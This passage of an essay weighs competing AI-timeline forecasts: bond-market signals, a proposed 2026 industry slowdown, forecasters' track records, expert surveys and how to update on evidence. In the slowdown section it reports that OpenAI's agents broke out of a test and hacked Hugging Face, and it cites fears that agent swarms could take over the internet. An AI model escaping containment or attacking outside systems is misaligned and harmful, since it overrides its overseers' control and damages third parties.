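To check whether this was a coincidence, they picked random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the changes around those. After correcting for testing many kinds of bond, they found about a 4% chance of changes this large within 15 trading days either side of a release, and a 13% chance within 30 days. A test that made weaker assumptions about the timing of releases gave 8% and 15%. The pattern is suggestive, but many other events were moving bond prices at the time.

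Björkegren got a different result when he added open-weight models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around 24 closed releases and rose by about the same amount around 23 open ones, leaving an overall effect close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. Investors may care more about who will receive the gains from AI than about when AGI arrives.

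The simple theory also gives implausible numbers. Björkegren calculates that the first version's results imply a total fall of three percentage points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss. Investors would have had to start with a chance of at least 3% a year, which is about 60% over 30 years. It seems unlikely that bond traders believed this in early 2023. On the other reading, the models made investors lower their growth forecasts by 0.6–3 percentage points, a lot for an economy that usually grows by about 2% a year.

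There are several ways in which good news about AI could lower yields instead:

- Faster growth would bring in more tax, which would make government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, an essay written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, argues that falling yields therefore need not mean lower expectations of growth. But corporate bond yields fell too, and safer government debt would not by itself explain that.
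- The gains might go to wealthy households, which save a large share of their income and would buy more bonds.
- AI might make people less certain of their own future incomes, so they save more as a precaution.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory, arguing that the effect of economic growth on saving depends on what the growth provides. If AI only gave people more of what they already have, an extra dollar would be worth less to them later. But if it produced a treatment that added 30 healthy years to their lives, they might save as much as they could to afford it. The argument from extinction has a similar gap, because someone who expects a 30% chance of disaster still needs a pension in case it doesn't happen, and may not want to borrow heavily.

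In theory, yields can move in either direction, so low interest rates are only weak evidence for long timelines. But the movements in yields around model releases suggest that investors think AI matters to the whole economy.

### A deliberate slowdown

Progress could also slow if people choose to slow it. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged a slowdown in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken out during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei fears a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within 6–12 months.

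Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. His plan, as described in Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), has three parts:

1. Leading companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
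2. American companies agree on safety standards together, possibly with waivers from competition law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, so that nobody speeds up while others slow down. Amodei suggested that this might include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

AFP's *'Risks are serious'* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei, had already signed a petition in July asking the US government to help pace development. After Amodei's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that progress should be slower. Nadella supported outside evaluators and deliberate pacing, but didn't want a handful of companies to control the process.

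The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that OpenAI had already acted on its own, pausing the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold in September.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, rejected the proposal. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sided with him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes China's Global Times, which described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. *The AI safety debate*, in The Indian Express, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already have good reasons to make their AI safe. It also quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who thinks the plan is far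 too weak and wants an immediate, indefinite ban on developing more powerful AI.

Others doubted that the companies would slow down much. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quotes the investor Gene Munster, who compared the proposal to slowing from 200 miles an hour to 195. Each company would like its rivals to slow down, but would lose ground if it slowed down alone. The same problem exists between countries, though the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, partly because the American models that Chinese companies learn from would be less capable.

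So far there is little sign of a slowdown at Anthropic. KSL notes that METR was measuring the company's acceleration when Amodei published his essay. In late November, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI proposed using log-perplexity to measure the pace of development. Companies would need a measure like this before they could agree on a limit.

Even a successful pause might delay superintelligence by less than the length of the pause. If companies kept buying chips during a one-year pause, they would have four times as much compute at the end of it, and in the model from *Agreements Have a Clock* research would restart at twice the pace. A step that would have taken 12 months without the pause would then take seven, so the pause would delay it by only seven months. The delay would be closer to a full year if the pause also frightened investors into funding fewer chips. Shares in several large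 AI companies fell by 4–8% after Amodei's essay.

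## How earlier predictions fared, and what would tell the positions apart

It is too early to score most forecasts of superintelligence. But forecasters on every side have also made shorter-term predictions about benchmarks, revenue and the pace of research, and the dates for many of these have passed.

### The AI Futures Project's record

Daniel Kokotajlo became known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post describing the next five years of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander judges it a basically reasonable history of the period up to 2025, even though it was written before ChatGPT existed. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo expected American controls on chip exports in 2024 and an AI that could beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't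 happen.

The table gives Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median dates for AGI, by which they mean roughly TED-AI. The AI Futures Project inferred some of the older dates from the two forecasters' other statements.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
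| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast was about five years away in both December 2022 and January 2026, so his predicted date became about three years later over that period. Lifland's median was 39 years away in 2021 and later fell to nine.

The later dates forecast in December 2025 came mostly from a new forecasting model. With Lifland's settings, it put the superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat harder than the Automated Coder, in December 2031, five years later than one version of the old model had. The AI Futures Project attributes only about seven months of that difference to AI progressing more slowly than the old settings implied. Most of the rest came from allowing for diminishing returns and scarce experimental compute, and from lower projections of companies' chips and staff.

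Some newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the earlier "most likely" year with new medians. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, for example, contrasted autonomous coding in 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s, though it mentioned that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess. The AI Futures Project also complained that several papers had attributed to Kokotajlo the dates its website showed by default, which were based on Lifland's assumptions.

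The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Lifland's median date for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2032 in December to January 2030 in August. Most of that change must have happened by April, because the August update changed the forecasts only slightly.

In August, Lifland and his colleague Kokotajlo disagreed much more about how late the Automated Coder might arrive than about how early. Kokotajlo gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027 and October 2070.

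In November, Lifland and colleagues focused on SAR and TED-AI instead of the Automated Coder, so their new dates aren't directly comparable with August's dates for that milestone. Two comparisons use the same milestone in both months. In August, Kokotajlo gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. For TED-AI, Lifland's median had been January 2035, and in November every member of the group gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

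The group has also compared events with *AI 2027*. An early grading found that progress was at 65% of the scenario's speed. Second Thoughts objected that this figure relied mainly on benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By August, the group estimated the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. In November, it calculated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

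Much of the change in research uplift, from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it, probably came from METR's better information about Anthropic rather than from new progress alone. Forecasts that move by years in both directions within twelve months should have wide error bars, even when the forecasters explain each change carefully.

Shorter-range forecasts look better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which people predicted the events of 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The same people's median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks supports that date only a little, because Erdil and others with much later dates expected similar scores.

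### Predictions of a plateau

Marcus's claim in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall is hard to score because it had no deadline. Shapira (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, reviewed Marcus's predictions about AGI from the same year and concluded that they had failed badly. Shapira campaigns about the dangers of AI, so a sceptic might judge the predictions less harshly. But anyone who took Marcus's claim to mean that AI would soon stop improving at mathematics and programming was wrong.

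The reports of a slowdown in late 2024 were more accurate, at least about OpenAI's pretraining, and some forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025. After GPT-5 came out, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. It said most routes to fully automated AI research by then would need a large break in the trend.

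Late 2026 may have brought such a break. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for the latest models, whose 50% horizon is about 40 hours, their 80% horizon is about 8 hours. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 4.4 more doublings. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen around March 2028. Redwood's prediction could still be right, but with only a few months to spare.

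In December 2025, even Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would probably slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. In the first year, the trends have instead sped up, at least on software tasks.

### Predictions of a crash

People who predict a financial bust rarely give a date. Zitron comes close, because he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to owe their cloud suppliers over $200 billion in 2027. If they pay that out of revenue and still fund staff and research, his account of their finances will have been too pessimistic. He will have been at least partly right if they have to raise the money from investors or renegotiate their contracts.

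Baker was warning about American housing by 2002, six years before the financial crisis. He was right about the danger, but someone who sold a house on his advice in 2002 could have waited years for prices to fall. Likewise, a warning in 2026 that AI investors will lose money could prove correct only after several profitable years.

So far the pessimists have been right that AI shares were vulnerable and that cheap models would become very good. Their predictions about revenue have been less accurate, given how fast Anthropic's revenue has grown.

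Optimists about AI can lose money too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has predicted extremely rapid AI progress, ran a hedge fund called Situational Awareness. According to reports that Shapira lists, heavy losses helped reduce the fund's assets to $10 billion in July 2026, although the wider stock market was calm. The fund's lenders had demanded more collateral. An investor who borrows heavily can go broke during a temporary fall in prices, even if the forecast behind the investment later comes true.

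### Predictions by company leaders

Some of the worst predictions have come from people with a direct interest in AI companies. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known forecasts by September. One was a hit, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It counted four as misses:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
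- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Five claims is a tiny sample, and the site picks the loudest ones, which are probably less accurate than average. Some predictions may also have been early rather than wrong. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so Amodei's figure may be reached only a year or two late. That delay matters little to an economist studying the next 30 years, but a lot to a company that has to repay a loan in 2027.

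### What surveys of experts found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the largest such survey at the time. It is the source of the median dates of 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. Both questions were about when automation would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, but only the question about tasks included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

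A small change in the question halved the predicted wait for the first milestone. Half the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach it within a fixed number of years, and their answers put an even chance 34 years away. The other half gave the number of years it would take to reach a fixed probability, and their answers put an even chance 17 years away. Both questions were meant to measure the same beliefs, so a difference of a few years between two surveys may mean very little.

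The survey also asked about an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent considered this about as likely as not. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at every profession was only 10% within two years of human-level AI, and 60% within thirty years.

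A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts. Arvind Narayanan, whose view of AI as a normal technology differs sharply from Kokotajlo's, co-wrote the paper describing it, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The Institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

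The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked panellists to estimate when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

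| Survey | Milestone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | AI better and cheaper at every task | – | 2047 | – |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | – | 2116 | – |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, *if* this happens before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same, with the same condition | – | 2047 | – |

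The condition in the last two rows is easy to miss. The median expert gave only an 80% chance that the panel would agree on AGI before 2100. Multiplying that by the even chance for 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the unconditional median would be somewhere around 2057. (This is approximate, because a median expert's answers to two questions may come from different people.)

An earlier LEAP report had a similar problem. Its question about rapid AI progress asked panellists to predict the panel's later judgement, but the report treated their answers as ordinary probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

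Both surveys predate the mathematical results and METR's report of autumn 2026, and AI has already progressed faster than some of LEAP's forecasts. In April, when the record for METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 3.1 hours. Experts gave an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. If the estimate above is right, AI has just about reached 8 hours already.

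For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Institute asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Bazir reports that the experts gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, the 20% comes to about 4% a year. AI solved both the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem within about 15 months.

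One surprise doesn't prove that forecasters are biased, and AI researchers have also expected progress too soon. Between 2016 and the surveys of 2022 and 2023, their expected dates moved later for 15 of 18 specific tasks. But most of the recent surprises have been advances that came earlier than expected. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable. A survey taken today would probably give earlier dates, though how much earlier is unknown.

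### Incentives and withheld evidence

Almost everyone in the dispute has some reason to prefer one answer. AI companies can attract investors and talented staff more easily if superintelligence seems close. They have the opposite incentive when a finding of fast progress would trigger their own safety rules or alarm a regulator. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told 80,000 Hours that company leaders' statements might well contain a lot of marketing hype, but that many of their researchers believe them.

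Outside the companies, people who warn about AI depend on public concern for attention and donations. Shapira attacked Marcus's predictions and appealed for donations in the same programme. In April 2025, Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project also worked for a venture capital firm that had invested early in Anthropic. Enthusiasm about AI would have greatly increased the value of that stake, but the pause that Lifland and colleagues want would probably reduce it.

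LeCun and Sutton need backers for their alternatives to language models, and critics such as Marcus and Zitron have built audiences that expect criticism. Erdil's job at Google DeepMind gives him no obvious incentive to predict late dates. Metacast notes that Patel, who hosted Erdil's debate with Kokotajlo, has invested in Mechanize, the start-up Erdil co-founded.

Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey that compared economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The AI experts expected the largest economic gains from AI, which Klement attributes partly to self-interest, or "talking your own book". They may also know more about the technology. Their self-interest is a reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't determine whether their forecasts are right.

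The redactions in METR's report make that checking harder. Without the redacted evidence, sceptics can't check it for mistakes and optimists can't use it to answer them. Both have to rely on how much they trust METR and Anthropic, so people who start with different levels of trust can disagree as much after reading the report as they did before.

### Predictions that will soon come due

| Deadline | Who | Prediction or goal |
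|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Anthropic | "Powerful AI" will exist |
| Early 2027 | LeCun | It will be obvious to everyone that AI needs a new paradigm |
| End of 2027 | Kokotajlo | Superintelligence |
| End of 2027 | Erdil | AI can beat any video game on Steam, and control robots that do simple physical tasks at roughly human speed |
| March 2028 | Altman | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher |
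| End of 2028 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | 60% chance of recursive self-improvement |
| End of 2033 | Moll and Imas | US growth per person stays below 15% in every year |

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic credit for making a prediction but argues that it is unlikely to come true. A miss seems likely because the deadline is so close and models are still unreliable at work without clear tests. Altman called his date an internal goal and said that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet it. Clark's figure appears in the notes to Shapira (2026), *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*. Judging these predictions depends on what counts as recursive self-improvement, since the head of Google DeepMind says it is already a major factor in his lab's progress.

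Erdil's predictions are much easier to check. Patel reports that Erdil expects AI to beat any game on Steam, a large online shop for computer games, and gives folding laundry as an example of a physical task. Judges would still need to agree on some rules. Beating a game would show much less if developers had trained the model on it for months than if the model had never seen it. Similarly, a robot that folds one brand of towel on a clean table is much easier to build than one that can fold everything in a stranger's laundry basket.

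Success on unfamiliar games would be hard to reconcile with the view that current methods fail on unfamiliar tasks. It would do little to settle the argument between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who both expect rapid progress in 2027.

Moll and Imas's bet is the clearest one still open, but it concerns economic growth rather than what AI can do. At Astral Codex Ten, a reader offered Scott Alexander a bet, reasoning that his forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 should make him willing to bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028. But Alexander gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of AGI. On his numbers, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and AI doing half of those jobs by 2037 is about one in eight, so he should accept a bet on that outcome only if it pays more than seven to one.

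Bets about superintelligence have a further problem, which is that someone who expects it to kill everyone, or to make everyone rich, has little use for winnings afterwards. The sceptic can solve this by paying first. Suppose she gives a believer $1,000 today, and he promises to pay her $3,000 at the end of 2030 if superintelligence hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for him if he thinks the chance of superintelligence by then is above two-thirds. She has to be able to trust him to pay.

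### What to watch from 2027 to 2030

People often agree about a result but disagree about what it means. Forecasters can't reinterpret an awkward result so easily if they say beforehand what it would imply. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate, given various hypothetical test results. In December 2025, Kokotajlo similarly said that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to shorter timelines, and growth of twofold or less to longer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter was more than five times that of a year earlier.

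Few people in the dispute have published predictions this specific, so most entries in the next table are inferred from their arguments, and the numbers are illustrative.

| Observation | Superintelligence soon | Gradual improvement | Current methods stall | Investors lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research with experimental compute held at its old trend | Doubles again by the end of 2027 | Rises slowly, or stays near its present level | Falls back | No prediction |
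| Agents' unaided success on real research tasks of 4–8 hours (35% at OpenAI in October 2026) | Above 80% by early 2028 | Reaches 80% around 2030 | Stays near half | No prediction |
| Quality of work that a computer can't check, such as designing evaluations | Matches experts within about a year of automated AI research | Stays years behind mathematics and programming | Hardly improves | No prediction |
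| AI beats unfamiliar games, and robots fold laundry at human speed, in 2027 | Yes | Yes, according to Erdil | No, unless a new method arrives | No prediction |
| Revenue per dollar of computing cost (about $1.70 at Anthropic in late 2026) | Rises quickly, unless rivals match the leader | Rises slowly | Rises while companies cut research, then falls | Stays too low to repay the equipment |
| Price of the best models | Stays high while one company leads | Falls slowly for each level of ability | Falls to the price of open-weight models | Falls close to the price of open-weight models |
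| Several large AI borrowers default by 2030 | Possible | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
| A small neocloud defaults | **Fits every position** | | | |
| AI shares fall by a third | **Fits every position** | | | |
| AI solves another famous mathematical problem | **Fits every position** | | | |

The research speed row is the most informative about timelines, provided companies publish how much compute they used for experiments. Without that figure, a company could double its speed by buying more chips, and optimists would credit AI. The revenue and price rows are more useful for judging whether investors will do well, because a company can build a very capable model and still have to sell it at a low price.

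Success on unfamiliar kinds of work would also be more informative than another mathematical proof, because Marcus, Erdil and Kokotajlo can all explain progress in a field where computers check the answers. If models started designing evaluations that METR's staff found useful, that would be harder for the sceptics to explain.

A deliberate slowdown would make the positions harder to tell apart. If companies agreed to limit their training runs in 2027, slow progress that year would be weak evidence of what they could have built without the limits.

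### How far one observation should move someone

Suppose a reader gives a 25% chance to superintelligence arriving within a few years, 50% to gradual improvement and 25% to a stall. She decides to watch for whether outsiders with full access to a leading company find, by the end of 2027, that its research speed has doubled again without extra compute. She then estimates how likely this finding would be under each position.

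| Position | Before | Chance of the finding if the position is true | After the finding | If there is no such finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence soon | 25% | 50% | 69% | 15% |
| Gradual improvement | 50% | 10% | 28% | 55% |
| Current methods stall | 25% | 2% | 3% | 30% |

To get the fourth column, she multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the finding under that position, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The likelihood ratio, 50% to 10%, is 5, so the finding would raise the odds of superintelligence soon against gradual improvement from 1:2 to 5:2. It would change her view a lot because it would be surprising unless superintelligence were close. Its absence would change her view much less, because the finding had only a 50% chance under the optimistic position.

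Now suppose the company redacts the evidence, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that such a report would appear whatever the truth was. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to about 1.8, and her probability of near-term superintelligence rises only from 25% to 38%.

Testing Erdil's prediction about games would mainly help show whether current methods are stalling. Someone might give AI an 80% chance of succeeding if superintelligence is near, 60% if progress is gradual and 10% if current methods stall. Success would then cut their probability of a stall from 25% to 5%, but raise their probability of superintelligence soon only to 38% and of gradual progress to 57%. If they considered a small neocloud's default equally likely under all three, it should leave their probabilities unchanged.

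A reader can multiply likelihood ratios from several observations only if the observations are independent. Three reports based on the same Anthropic survey, each with a ratio of 2, don't give a combined ratio of 8, because a mistake in the survey would affect all three.
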